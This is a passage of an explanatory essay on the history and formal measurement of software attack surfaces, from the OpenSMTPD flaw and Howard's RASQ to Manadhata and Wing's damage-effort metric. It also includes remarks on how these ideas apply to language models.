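# The software attack surface and its application to neural networks

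## Attack surface, privilege and trust: the terms and their origins

In computer security, the attack surface of a system is the set of places where an outsider can try to get in, interfere with the system or take information out of it. Engineers use the idea to compare products and decide which features to switch off. More recently, they have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The idea builds on older work about what each program in a computer is allowed to do and which programs all the others have to rely on.

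### One flaw in a mail server

A mail server accepts messages from other computers and delivers them to local users' mailboxes. OpenSMTPD is a free, open-source mail server from the OpenBSD operating system project. In January 2020 the security company Qualys disclosed a serious flaw in it. CERT/CC's *OpenSMTPD vulnerable to local privilege escalation and remote code execution* (2020), a bulletin from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, traces the flaw to the function that checks mail addresses. The function should have rejected any address with an invalid name and no domain, but it added a domain and accepted the address.

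The server then copied the sender's address into the command that delivers the message (finders' advisory, Openwall, 2020). The program that runs commands treats some punctuation marks as instructions; a semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another. An attacker who put such marks in the sender field could make the machine run any command as root, the account with permission to do everything.

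The faulty check is the *vulnerability*, a defect that lets someone break the system's rules. The *exploit* is the input that takes advantage of it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-7247* (2020), an entry on the flaw from the makers of a Linux system, distinguishes the defect, a wrong return value after a failed check, from the exploit, a mail session with a crafted sender address. An *entry point* is a place where a system receives data from its environment, such as the code that reads the sender field. An *exit point* is where it sends data out, as when the server replies to another machine. An outside party connects through a *channel*, here a network socket.

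The attack surface also includes *untrusted data items*, which are stored data that both the adversary and the system can reach. A mailbox file is one, because it holds text that a stranger wrote and that a mail reader will later open. *Privilege* is what a piece of code, or whoever takes it over, is allowed to do. In this case the code ran as root, so one bad address was enough to give an attacker control of the whole machine.

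Who could exploit the flaw depended on how the server was configured. The Register's *Anatomy of OpenBSD's OpenSMTPD hijack hole* (2020) reports that in the default configuration, only a person who already had an account on the machine could use it. If the server instead listened on all its network interfaces and accepted outside mail, a remote attacker could use it too. The vulnerability was the same in both configurations, but the attack surface was larger in the second. An administrator who had closed the server to outside mail had therefore blocked the remote attack without knowing that the flaw existed. The main practical argument for reducing attack surface is that it gives some protection against flaws nobody has found yet.

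### Six meanings of one phrase

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for federal agencies, gives three nearly identical definitions of *attack surface*. Each describes it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker "can try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" the system. A point belongs to the set whether or not it contains a flaw, because the attacker only has to be able to try.

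Usage is much looser than this. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed literature from 2000 onwards, starting three years before Michael Howard introduced "attack surface" as a software term, and narrowed 1,433 candidates to 644 works. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition, 86 cited one and 48 offered their own. The remaining 51 turned out to be irrelevant, and excluding them raises the share without a definition to about 77%. The search closed in June 2016, so the figures cannot show how writers on language models use the phrase.

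Only 41 of the works discussed the attack surface of a particular function, file or software package. The reviewers classed 352 as using the phrase theoretically, though that group also included works whose level of detail they could not determine.

Other works had cited 19 of the definitions at least once, and the reviewers then sorted these into six themes. The right-hand column below shows how each theme applies to the mail server.

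| Theme | What makes up the attack surface | In the mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The program's methods, data channels and data | The code that reads addresses, the socket, the mailbox files |
| Adversaries | All the ways an attacker could cause damage | The sender field, given a workable attack on it |
| Flows | The paths of data and control open to a user | More paths for an account holder than for a stranger |
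| Features | A list of available avenues, such as open ports and running services | The mail service and its open port |
| Barriers | The defences that prevent attacks | The address check and any firewall |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The flaws that users can reach | The faulty check, until someone repairs it |

These differences affect what counts as an improvement. If OpenSMTPD had no other flaw, repairing the address check would eliminate its attack surface under the last theme but leave it unchanged under the first. Theisen and colleagues treat a definition by Howard and two co-authors, which falls under Methods, as canonical, but they advise writers to choose the theme that suits their field and state their choice.

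From here on, *attack surface* means the parts of a system that an adversary can use to enter it, affect it or take data out of it. This follows NIST's wording and is close to the Methods theme. A part counts if an adversary can reach it, whether or not it has a flaw. The definition doesn't specify what the parts are, which makes it useful for systems that have no list of services to count.

### Least privilege and economy of mechanism

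The harm an attacker can do through an entry point depends on the privilege of the code behind it. Rules for granting privilege are much older than the concept of an attack surface. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two of which matter most here.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an error or an accident. It also reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit for possible misuse. If OpenSMTPD had delivered mail under an account that could only add messages to mailboxes, the same bad address would have exposed only the mailboxes.

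*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that security requires this because some bugs go unnoticed in normal use. Users notice an ordinary bug because something stops working, but they don't notice one that allows improper access because they never try to get in that way. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little code. The OpenSMTPD flaw is a good example, since legitimate mail seldom combines an invalid name with a missing domain.

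Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They had more doubts about "work factor", a principle from physical security that compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, and a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in under half a second. Many other protections don't allow such a calculation, because the attacker gets past them by searching for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very difficult to estimate how long that search will take. Later attempts to measure attack surfaces by the attacker's effort face the same difficulty.

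### The reference monitor and the trusted core

Limits on privilege work only if some mechanism enforces them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, studied this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Barriers around the machine do not protect such a system, because the attacker may be a legitimate user.

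The proposed solution was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks a list of what the user may do every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the checks has defeated them.
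- It must run every time. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson then applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. This included the times when it read or wrote data on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had already broken into the system, so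 it was not tamper-proof either.

Such "tiger teams", groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, were the usual alternative to proof. Anderson doubted their value. Every known team had succeeded, but even a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. The same objection applies to any security claim based on failed attacks.

By the end of the decade the monitor had grown into a broader concept, the *trusted computing base*. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined it as the totality of an operating system's access control mechanisms and described it as an implementation of Anderson's monitor. The base contains every mechanism that security depends on, so proving it correct is enough to show that the whole system is secure, and the remaining software cannot break the security rules however bad it is. Nibaldi therefore advised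 designers to keep everything unrelated to security out of the base.

A plainer name for the same thing is the *trusted core*, meaning the components that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" here means that the system relies on these components, whether or not they are reliable. Some researchers now ask whether a language model can be part of the core, since it may not be trustworthy.

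The attack surface is the part of a system that an adversary can act on, and the trusted core is the part that must not fail. The two can overlap. OpenSMTPD's address check belonged to both, because in the open configuration any stranger could supply its input and the safety of the whole machine depended on its result.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every access correctly and still do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that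 the compiler had permission to write there, so it allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the operators who installed it, but could not indicate which authority a given request relied on. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the operators granted the extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write to it. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

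Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody can hand over a capability they do not hold. "Confused deputy" is now the general term for a program that an outsider induces to misuse its privileges.

### What a language model is

The ideas above come from software that people write, in which each check has a place in the code and a programmer can say what it ought to do. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*, of which large models have billions. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. The training procedure compares the network's output with examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A language model is a neural network that developers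 train first to predict the next piece of a text, and then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. It processes text as *tokens*, words or fragments of words in numerical form. To write an answer, it computes a probability for each possible next token; the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The *context window* is all the text that the model reads at once, whatever its source. It can include the developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page or e-mail that the system has fetched, and the answer so far. Special tokens can mark where each part begins, but the model processes everything as one sequence with the same weights. OpenSMTPD was supposed to keep an address separate from a command, and a programmer could restore that separation by correcting one function, but a language model has no function that enforces such a separation.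 It also has no separate code for translating, programming or refusing a request, because the same weights produce all of these abilities. There is also no written specification that settles which output is correct for each possible text. Some developers publish guidelines for their models' behaviour, but these state aims in ordinary language, and nobody can check the weights against them line by line. A developer who discovers a harmful response therefore has no faulty line of code to correct, and must either train the model further or add controls around it.

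## 2003: counting the ways into Windows

In early 2003 Microsoft was about to release Windows Server 2003, an operating system for machines that host websites and company networks. Michael Howard, a security manager at the company, was helping its product groups reduce what an attacker could reach, and the groups wanted to know how much safer the next release would be than the current one. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) recalls asking many academics and concluding that the industry did not know how to define an answer, let alone give one.

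### Why bug counts fell short

Companies already counted the bugs in a product's code and the public bulletins about its flaws. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Jon Pincus of Microsoft's research arm and Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, object to both measures. They argue that a bug count misses undiscovered bugs, any of which an attacker might use, and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. A bulletin count ignores how the owner has set up the machine, although many flaws matter only when a certain feature is on.

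A dispute two years later illustrates the problem. According to Network Computing's *Controversial Report Finds Windows More Secure Than Linux*, a Microsoft executive claimed that Red Hat's version of Linux had 34 vulnerabilities so far in 2005, compared with 15 for Windows Server 2003. Red Hat's head of security response replied that three of Microsoft's flaws were critical and none of Red Hat's were.

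A record of past attacks is no better a guide. *Determining Relative Attack Surface* (Howard, 2007), a patent filed in June 2003, points out that a weak product may look safe only because nobody has attacked it yet, while a stronger one may look bad because one very skilled attacker got in.

Howard decided to count opportunities for attack instead. He called the result "attackability" and distinguished it from vulnerability. Robbers will always be interested in banks, but not every bank is easy to rob. Wing's slides on *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* express the reasoning as a formula, in which features to attack times security bugs equals exploits. This is a rule of thumb, since bugs are not spread evenly across features.

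### The quotient and its weights

Howard's group went through old Windows vulnerabilities, worked out which route each attack had used, and arrived at 17 "attack vectors". The group gave each vector a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. The Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) is the sum of the weights of everything present on a running machine:

RASQ = Σᵥ Σᵢ ω(vᵢ)

Here *v* runs over the types of vector and *i* over the instances of each type on the machine, and ω is the weight of one instance. Despite the name, the calculation involves no division.

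Pincus and Wing noticed that the list left out programs that help an attack along without being its target, such as the engines that run scripts in web pages and e-mails. The three authors added three vectors for these, which made 20, and published the weights:

| Group | Item | Weight for each |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Open network socket | 1.0 |
| Channels | Remote procedure call endpoint (a function that other machines can call) | 0.9 |
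| Channels | Anonymous connection to a pipe or shared directory | 0.9 |
| Channels | Named pipe (a link between programs, sometimes across a network) | 0.8 |
| Processes | Service (a program that runs in the background) | 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
| Processes | Web handler or web server filter | 1.0 |
| Processes | Web page that runs code | 0.6 |
| Data | User account | 0.7, plus 0.9 for administrators, plus 0.9 for the guest account |
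| Data | Shared directory, file or registry key (a stored setting) that anyone may change | 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 |
| Data | Web directory from which programs can run | 1.0 |
| Enablers (added later) | VBScript, JScript or ActiveX, for each of two applications that runs it | 1.0 |

A service that runs by default as administrator scores 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1. If it listens on one network socket, that adds 1.0, for a total of 3.1. Disabling the service removes the full 3.1. Moving it to an ordinary account, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, would remove only 0.9, leaving 2.2.

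Many minor items can outweigh a few serious ones. The patent's example is a machine with 16 open sockets, 18 remote procedure call endpoints and 39 named pipes. The sockets contribute 16 × 1.0 = 16 and the endpoints 18 × 0.9 = 16.2. At the paper's weight of 0.8, the pipes would contribute 39 × 0.8 = 31.2, almost as much as the sockets and endpoints combined.

Adding the groups separately also loses the connections between them. Suppose a machine runs one default service as administrator (2.1) and another under an ordinary account (1.2), and only one of them listens on a socket (1.0). The total is 4.3 whichever service is listening, although a stranger who takes over the listening service gains control of the machine only if that service runs as administrator. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the calculation simple loses this information.

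### Scores for seven versions of Windows

Howard's article gives these results for the original 17 vectors:

| Version of Windows | Score |
|---|---|
| NT 4.0 | 316.9 |
| NT 4.0 with its web server | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Server 2003 with its web server | 188.8 |

Server 2003 scored about half as much as Windows 2000. Windows 2000 ran its web server by default and Server 2003 did not, but that explains little of the gap, because turning on the web server in Server 2003 adds only 14.9 points, compared with 281 in NT 4.0. Microsoft had redesigned the web server and changed much else. Howard (2003), in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, says that one of the first steps was to turn off less commonly used services. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Delivers Higher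 Level of Security Without Compromising Functionality* reports that more than 20 services were off by default or ran with reduced privileges.

As a check, Howard, Pincus and Wing applied Microsoft's security checklists to two older systems and measured them again. The score fell by about a third on NT 4.0 with its web server, from 598.3 to 395.4, and by 11% on Windows 2000, from 342.2 to 305.1. The starting scores differ from those in Howard's table, and the longer list of vectors cannot fully explain the difference. Each new vector adds a whole number of points, yet the NT score is 0.4 higher than in Howard's table and the Windows 2000 score is lower. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared directly.

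The check is also partly circular. The checklists tell an administrator to disable services, remove accounts and tighten permissions, which are the things the quotient adds up, so the score was bound to fall. The authors also offer some outside evidence, including that locked-down machines escaped the Code Red worm. But an 11% lower score can accompany complete protection from a major worm, so the size of a drop is a poor measure of the benefit. The authors thought it was too early to draw conclusions about Server 2003 from experience.

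Microsoft was less careful in its marketing. At the launch in April 2003, its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, claimed "60 percent less attack surface area" than NT 4.0 with Service Pack 3, an early set of updates. Howard's table doesn't include that version, but his figures show a 45% reduction from NT 4.0 with the later Service Pack 6a. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, questioned whether "surface area" was a useful metaphor, since attackers choose where to strike rather than hitting a target at random. He also worried that the promise of safety might encourage companies to install servers without firewalls or trained administrators.

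The quotient also leaves out popularity, which Howard had named as one reason why a flaw becomes a serious problem. Bekker (2004), in *Analyst Firm Questions Security of Windows 2003 for Critical Applications*, reports that the Burton Group saw clear progress in Server 2003 but still preferred Unix and Linux for critical work because they attracted fewer large-scale attacks.

### Vulnerability as unintended behaviour

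The quotient began as a practical count. Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted a theory of what it counted, so they described a computer system as a *state machine*. A state is the current values of all the system's data and processes, and each action takes the system from one state to another. A state machine has four parts: the possible states, the states it may start in, the actions, and the rules for where each action can lead from each state. The machine's behaviour, Beh, is the set of all sequences of states and actions it can go through.

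The authors then imagine two such machines, one that behaves as the designers intended and one that behaves as the real system does. Vulnerabilities give rise to the difference between them:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

The minus sign means "in the first set but not in the second". A system that does less than its designers intended may be useless, but it is not vulnerable in this sense. In the paper's standard example, a program should process inputs of up to 512 characters and stop with an error on anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can hide code in a longer input and make the program run it. That sequence is in Beh(Actual) but not in Beh(Intend).

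An attack is a sequence of actions that uses at least one vulnerability and ends in a state the attacker wants. Attackers need *targets*, the processes or data they want to control, and *enablers*, other parts of the system that help them. They reach both through channels, within the limits set by access rights. More targets, more channels or more generous access rights make the attack surface larger.

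The paper applies this to a flaw that Microsoft announced in February 2002. The Windows component that displayed web pages mishandled embedded objects longer than 512 bytes. Attackers could reach this flaw in two ways, because both the browser and the mail program used the component. They could put such an object on a website and wait for the victim's browser to fetch it, or send it in an e-mail for the victim to open or preview. If the mail program treated incoming messages as restricted, the attack failed by e-mail but still worked through the web.

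Developers can observe what a language model does, but they can't carry out the subtraction exactly because Beh(Intend) has no precise definition without a full specification.

### Carriers, executables and eval functions

Many attacks depend on a program treating data as instructions. The paper calls data that a program can run an *executable*, and the file or message that contains it a *carrier*. An *eval function* is anything that carries out an executable's instructions. Browsers, mail programs, databases and scripting engines can all be eval functions, and two of them may do different things with the same executable.

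A typical worm sends a carrier to the victim's machine, where a program extracts the executable and an eval function runs it. In the OpenSMTPD attack, the crafted sender address contained the executable, and the program that runs commands was the eval function.

This vocabulary explains why some familiar advice works. Turning off macros, the small programs inside office documents, removes an eval function for one type of data. Blocking e-mail attachments leaves the eval functions in place but keeps executables from reaching them. Both measures require the system to distinguish executables from other data, or at least one file type from another.

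A language model behaves somewhat like an eval function for ordinary language, because a sentence in a document can change what the model does next. There is no setting to turn this off, as there is for macros.

### Limits of a single score

Howard warned in his article that the numbers are meaningful only in comparisons between similar products. The paper he co-authored rules out comparing Windows with Linux because the two have different attack vectors and face different threats. The patent, by contrast, presents the quotient as a way to compare competing products. The article and the paper are more convincing, because the weights came from the history of Windows and the method doesn't make a point on one system equal to a point on another.

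A score also describes a particular configuration, so an owner who turns features back on loses the benefit of the safer defaults. Howard and colleagues add that defaults still matter across many machines, because if 95% of owners never change them, most machines stay in the safer state.

Their most basic objection is that the sum treats sockets, accounts and files as interchangeable, although they are different kinds of thing. With equal weights, a system with ten instances of one vector and none of another would get the same score as a system with the reverse, despite their different weaknesses. They therefore recommend comparing the counts for each vector separately.

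Howard's article *Attack Surface* (2004) gives developers similar advice. It tells them to list a product's ports, services, accounts and other exposed items at the start of development, then count them again every week. In his example, a product loses one TCP port and gains one UDP port, two kinds of network connection. These changes cancel out under the quotient's weights, but the list prompts an engineer to ask which feature opened the new port and who can reach it. Meanwhile, Wing and her student Pratyusa Manadhata began work on a formal metric to replace the hand-picked weights.

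### Many functions behind one point

Howard also pointed out that a developer could manipulate the score by *multiplexing*, or putting several functions behind a single point that the quotient counts once. He hoped software engineers were above "such silly games" and didn't discuss the problem further.

Suppose a server has ten services, each running by default as administrator and listening on its own socket. Together they score 10 × 3.1 = 31. A programmer merges them into one service that listens on one socket and uses the first word of each message to choose which of the ten functions to run. The score falls to 3.1, but an attacker can still reach the same code, with the same bugs and privileges, by starting a message with the right word. The merge may even make the server less secure, because the administrator can no longer switch off one function and keep the other nine.

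The paper comes close to a remedy in noting that a socket carrying several complex protocols should weigh more than a socket carrying one. The quotient already does something similar for web servers. It adds points for each handler, filter and page that runs code, even when all of them share one port. Such corrections require a list of what is behind the shared entry point, which an administrator can get for a web server from the machine's files and settings.

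A language model is multiplexed, though nobody designed it that way to improve a score. All its abilities are behind one text input, and the words of the request determine which of them it uses. If a company runs a model as one service behind one socket, the service and socket together contribute at most 3.1 points on the 2003 weights. That total is the same whether the model can only translate or can also write working exploits, and further training that adds a new ability doesn't change it.

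Giving the text input a larger weight would require a list of the model's abilities, and no settings file contains one. Testers can look for particular abilities, but failing to find one doesn't prove it is absent, just as a failed attack by one of Anderson's tiger teams didn't prove a system secure. An administrator also can't disable a single ability the way a Windows administrator disables a service. The software around the model is easier to deal with because its accounts, sockets, stored files and connected tools are still separate parts that an engineer can count and switch off.

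## 2004–2011: a formal metric weighted by damage and effort

### A trial on four versions of Linux

Howard's quotient covered only Windows, and its vectors and weights came from Windows experts. Manadhata and Wing (2004), in *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, tried the method on Linux. They had no list of attack vectors for Linux, so they searched MITRE's CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws, and noted which parts of Linux appeared in the entries. This gave them 14 "attack classes", such as open sockets, services that run as root and files that anyone can change.

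They measured Debian 3.0, the standard release of Red Hat 9.0, a version of Red Hat that Carnegie Mellon's computing staff had adapted, and a copy of the adapted version after a graduate student had used it for three months. They left out two classes that concern web servers, because the university's version came without one, and a third that nobody could count in practice. Two of the remaining 11 classes had the same count on all four systems. The other nine were as follows:

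| Attack class | Debian | Red Hat, standard | Red Hat, university | Same, after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sockets | 15 | 12 | 40 | 41 |
| Services running as root | 21 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Other services | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs that run as root whoever starts them | 54 | 54 | 72 | 72 |
| Local user accounts | 21 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| Accounts with root's identity or group | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
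| Accounts without a password | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Files anyone may change | 7 | 7 | 21 | 37 |
| Applications that run scripts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Manadhata and Wing found no systematic way to choose weights for Linux, so they compared the systems class by class. Standard Red Hat exceeded Debian in five classes, Debian exceeded Red Hat in one, and the two tied in the rest. They concluded that Red Hat was more exposed, and noted that this matched Debian's reputation. The counts alone can't determine which system is more exposed, because someone has to judge whether Debian's three additional open sockets matter more than Red Hat's five additional services running as root.

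The university's version exceeded standard Red Hat in seven classes, partly because the staff had added software for remote management and backup. They had also replaced some standard remote login programs with versions that used Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. People considered these versions safer, but a count of services could not reflect that difference.

Looking back on the trial, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) named two shortcomings of the method: nobody had defined "attack vector", and only an expert could list and weigh the vectors. Manadhata and Wing developed a replacement over several years. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) described attack surfaces along three general dimensions: methods, channels and data. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) expressed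 the idea using a kind of state machine, and the 2011 chapter sketches proofs based on that model.

### Programs, users and files as automata

The state machine is an *input/output automaton*. It has input actions, which its environment triggers; output actions, which affect the environment; and internal actions, which are hidden from the environment. Several automata can run in parallel. When one performs an output action, every automaton with an input action of the same name performs it simultaneously, and data passes between them.

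Manadhata and Wing treat each *method* of a program (a function or procedure) as an action. A method has a precondition, which must hold before it can run, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. In a standard I/O automaton, the environment can trigger any input action at any time. Manadhata and Wing drop that rule and require only that each action can run in at least one state the system can reach. A method can therefore be unavailable until, say, the caller has logged in.

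Everything outside a system *s* forms its environment, E = ⟨U, D, T⟩. U is a user, who represents the adversary. D is a store of data such as files, cookies and database records, and T is the set of all other systems. The user and the data store are automata too. For each data item, the store has one action for reading and one for writing, so an adversary can reach a program indirectly by writing a file that the program later reads.

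With these pieces in place, Manadhata and Wing could give exact definitions of terms that engineers had used loosely:

- A *direct entry point* is an input action of *s* that matches an output action of the user, the data store or another system.
- An *indirect entry point* is an internal action that receives data from another entry point. Formally, *m* is one if there is an entry point *m′* such that m′.post ⇒ m.pre, and some data item appears in both conditions. The rule applies repeatedly, so it follows the data from method to method.
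- *Exit points* mirror these definitions. A direct exit point sends data to the environment, and an indirect one passes data to another exit point.
- A *channel* is a variable in the system's state that must appear in the precondition of at least one direct entry or exit point.
- An *untrusted data item* is a lasting piece of data that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes.

The attack surface of *s* is then the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. The triple omits short-lived data, such as the text of a single request, because M already includes the methods that receive it.

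The faulty address check in OpenSMTPD is an indirect entry point because it receives the address from other code in the same program. A definition that included only code receiving data directly from outside the program would have excluded it.

### Larger surfaces and more potential attacks

System A has a larger attack surface than system B if M_A ⊇ M_B, C_A ⊇ C_B and I_A ⊇ I_B, and at least one of the three inclusions is strict, so that A has everything B has and something more. This ordering needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, it doesn't rank two servers if each has a method that the other lacks.

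The main result, Theorem 1, connects this ordering to attacks. A *schedule* is the sequence of actions in one run of the system together with its environment. A *potential attack* is any schedule that contains at least one input or output action of the system. If A has a larger attack surface than B, then

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)

so every potential attack on B is also possible on A, and A admits others besides.

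The proof starts with the case where A has one method, *m*, that B lacks. A can do everything B can, so A's potential attacks include all of B's. If *m* is a direct entry or exit point, something in the environment has the matching action, so A can take part in a schedule that contains *m* and B cannot. If *m* is indirect, some direct entry point leads to it or it leads to a direct exit point, so again A can follow a schedule that B cannot. An extra channel also gives A an extra method, because at least one method needs that channel to run and could never run on B. The same reasoning applies to extra data items.

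The theorem holds only if both systems face the same environment and attacker, have the same state variables, and have identical resources apart from those in their attack surfaces. A new release that only adds features meets these conditions fairly well. If a release adds one feature and removes another, the theorem does not apply. The model also leaves out the attacker's skill and equipment, so a system's attack surface is the same regardless of who attacks it.

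The definition of a potential attack doesn't mention harm, so an ordinary customer who logs in and reads a message performs one. The theorem establishes that a larger surface gives an outsider more things to try, but not how many of them would work. Manadhata and Wing also describe the result as a larger number of potential attacks, which is slightly more than they prove. A server that accepts requests indefinitely has infinitely many schedules, and an infinite set can contain another without having more members.

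### Damage potential divided by effort

To compare systems that set inclusion cannot rank, Manadhata and Wing had to weight the resources. They gave each one a *damage potential*, the harm an attacker can do by using it, and an *effort*, the work of acquiring the access rights it requires. Both depend on attributes that an engineer can look up:

| Resource | Damage potential depends on | Effort depends on |
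|---|---|---|
| Method | The privilege it runs with | The access rights needed to call it |
| Channel | Its protocol | The access rights needed to connect |
| Data item | Its type | The access rights needed to read or write it |

A method that runs as root has more damage potential than one that runs as an ordinary user. A file has more damage potential than a registry entry because a file can contain a program.

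"Effort" here covers becoming a logged-in user or an administrator, but not the work of finding a flaw or writing an exploit. The metric therefore doesn't require an estimate of that work, which Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted anyone could make.

Another theorem covers changes in these attributes. Suppose systems A and B have the same attack surface, but one of A's methods has more privilege than its counterpart in B, or is open to more people. Anything that can happen before or after the method in B can also happen before or after it in A. A therefore admits every potential attack that B does, or attacks(A) ⊇ attacks(B). Manadhata and Wing again describe this result as an increase, although the proof doesn't show that A admits any new attacks.

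For a numerical measure they divide damage potential by effort. They reason that an attacker weighs the two together, and may accept more work in return for a privilege level that opens further methods. The ratios are then added up separately for each dimension:

⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

Here *der* is the damage potential-effort ratio, and the sums run over the methods, channels and data items in the attack surface.

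The formula resembles the usual estimate of risk, which sums each event's probability times its consequence. The ratio corresponds to the consequence, and the probability for a method is the chance that it contains an exploitable flaw. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance reliably, so Manadhata and Wing set it to 1 for every method and did the same for channels and data items. They call this conservative because any method may turn out to have a flaw.

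Setting the probability to 1 does not affect the rankings, because any other constant would multiply all the scores equally. The more substantial assumption is that all methods are equally likely to be flawed. Carefully reviewed code and hurried code get the same score if they have the same privilege and access rights. The authors accept this, saying that their measure does not represent code quality.

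Manadhata and Wing also give an example in which adding up the damage-to-effort ratios gives a misleading result. One system has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first system has the larger total, 1,000 to 999, but is intuitively safer. They don't expect such extremes among similar programs, though a language model with one text input looks more like the system with a single, very dangerous entry point.

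### Two mail servers compared

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the metric to Courier-IMAP and Cyrus, two free programs that let people read mail stored on a server. Each had between 33,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code. The researchers marked where the code changes the program's privilege or checks a user's identity. They then used a tool to trace which methods call which others. A method counted as a direct entry point if it called one of a fixed list of standard input functions, and as a direct exit point if it called a standard output function. The researchers identified channels and files by running both servers and observing what the servers opened.

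They gave root a damage value of 5, the special "cyrus" account 4 and an ordinary logged-in user 3. For effort, administrator access cost 4, a normal login 3, and anonymous or unauthenticated access 1. With these values, their counts of direct entry and exit points produce the following scores:

| Server | Methods run as | Who can call them | Count | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
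| Courier | root | Anyone | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root | Logged-in users | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | logged-in user | Logged-in users | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| **Courier total** | | | | | **417.67** |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Anyone | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Anonymous users | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Logged-in users | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Administrators | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |
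| **Cyrus total** | | | | | **343.00** |

More than half of Courier's score comes from the 45 methods that run as root before anyone has logged in. If those methods could run with an ordinary user's privilege, their contribution would fall from 225 to 135 and Courier's total would fall to 327.67, below that of Cyrus. Reducing privilege therefore lowers the score, although it would not change a plain count of methods.

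The ranking is reversed for channels. Both servers listen on two network ports and use one local socket, but Cyrus opens a third port through which users edit their mail filters. Courier scores 1/1 + 1/1 + 1/4 = 2.25 and Cyrus scores 3.25. Courier scores 72.13 on data and Cyrus scores 66.50, mainly because Courier uses slightly more files that are open to everyone.

The metric keeps the three numbers separate, which avoids Howard's problem of adding sockets to files, but the administrator still has to decide which dimension matters most. Manadhata and colleagues advise an administrator who worries about an intruder gaining privileges to choose Cyrus, and one who worries about open channels to choose Courier.

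The researchers also measured less than their definition covered, because they had no tool that could trace indirect entry points automatically. They found some of these in the mail servers by following calls from the start of the program, but the table above covers only direct points. The totals published by Manadhata and colleagues, 522.00 for Courier and 383.60 for Cyrus, include the indirect points they found, although their own counts and values give only 473.67 for Courier. The score could still omit a function like OpenSMTPD's address check, which receives its text from other code, as well as channels and files that a program opens only in unusual circumstances. The metric also does not cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from sources such as timing or power use.

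### How the weights affect the ranking

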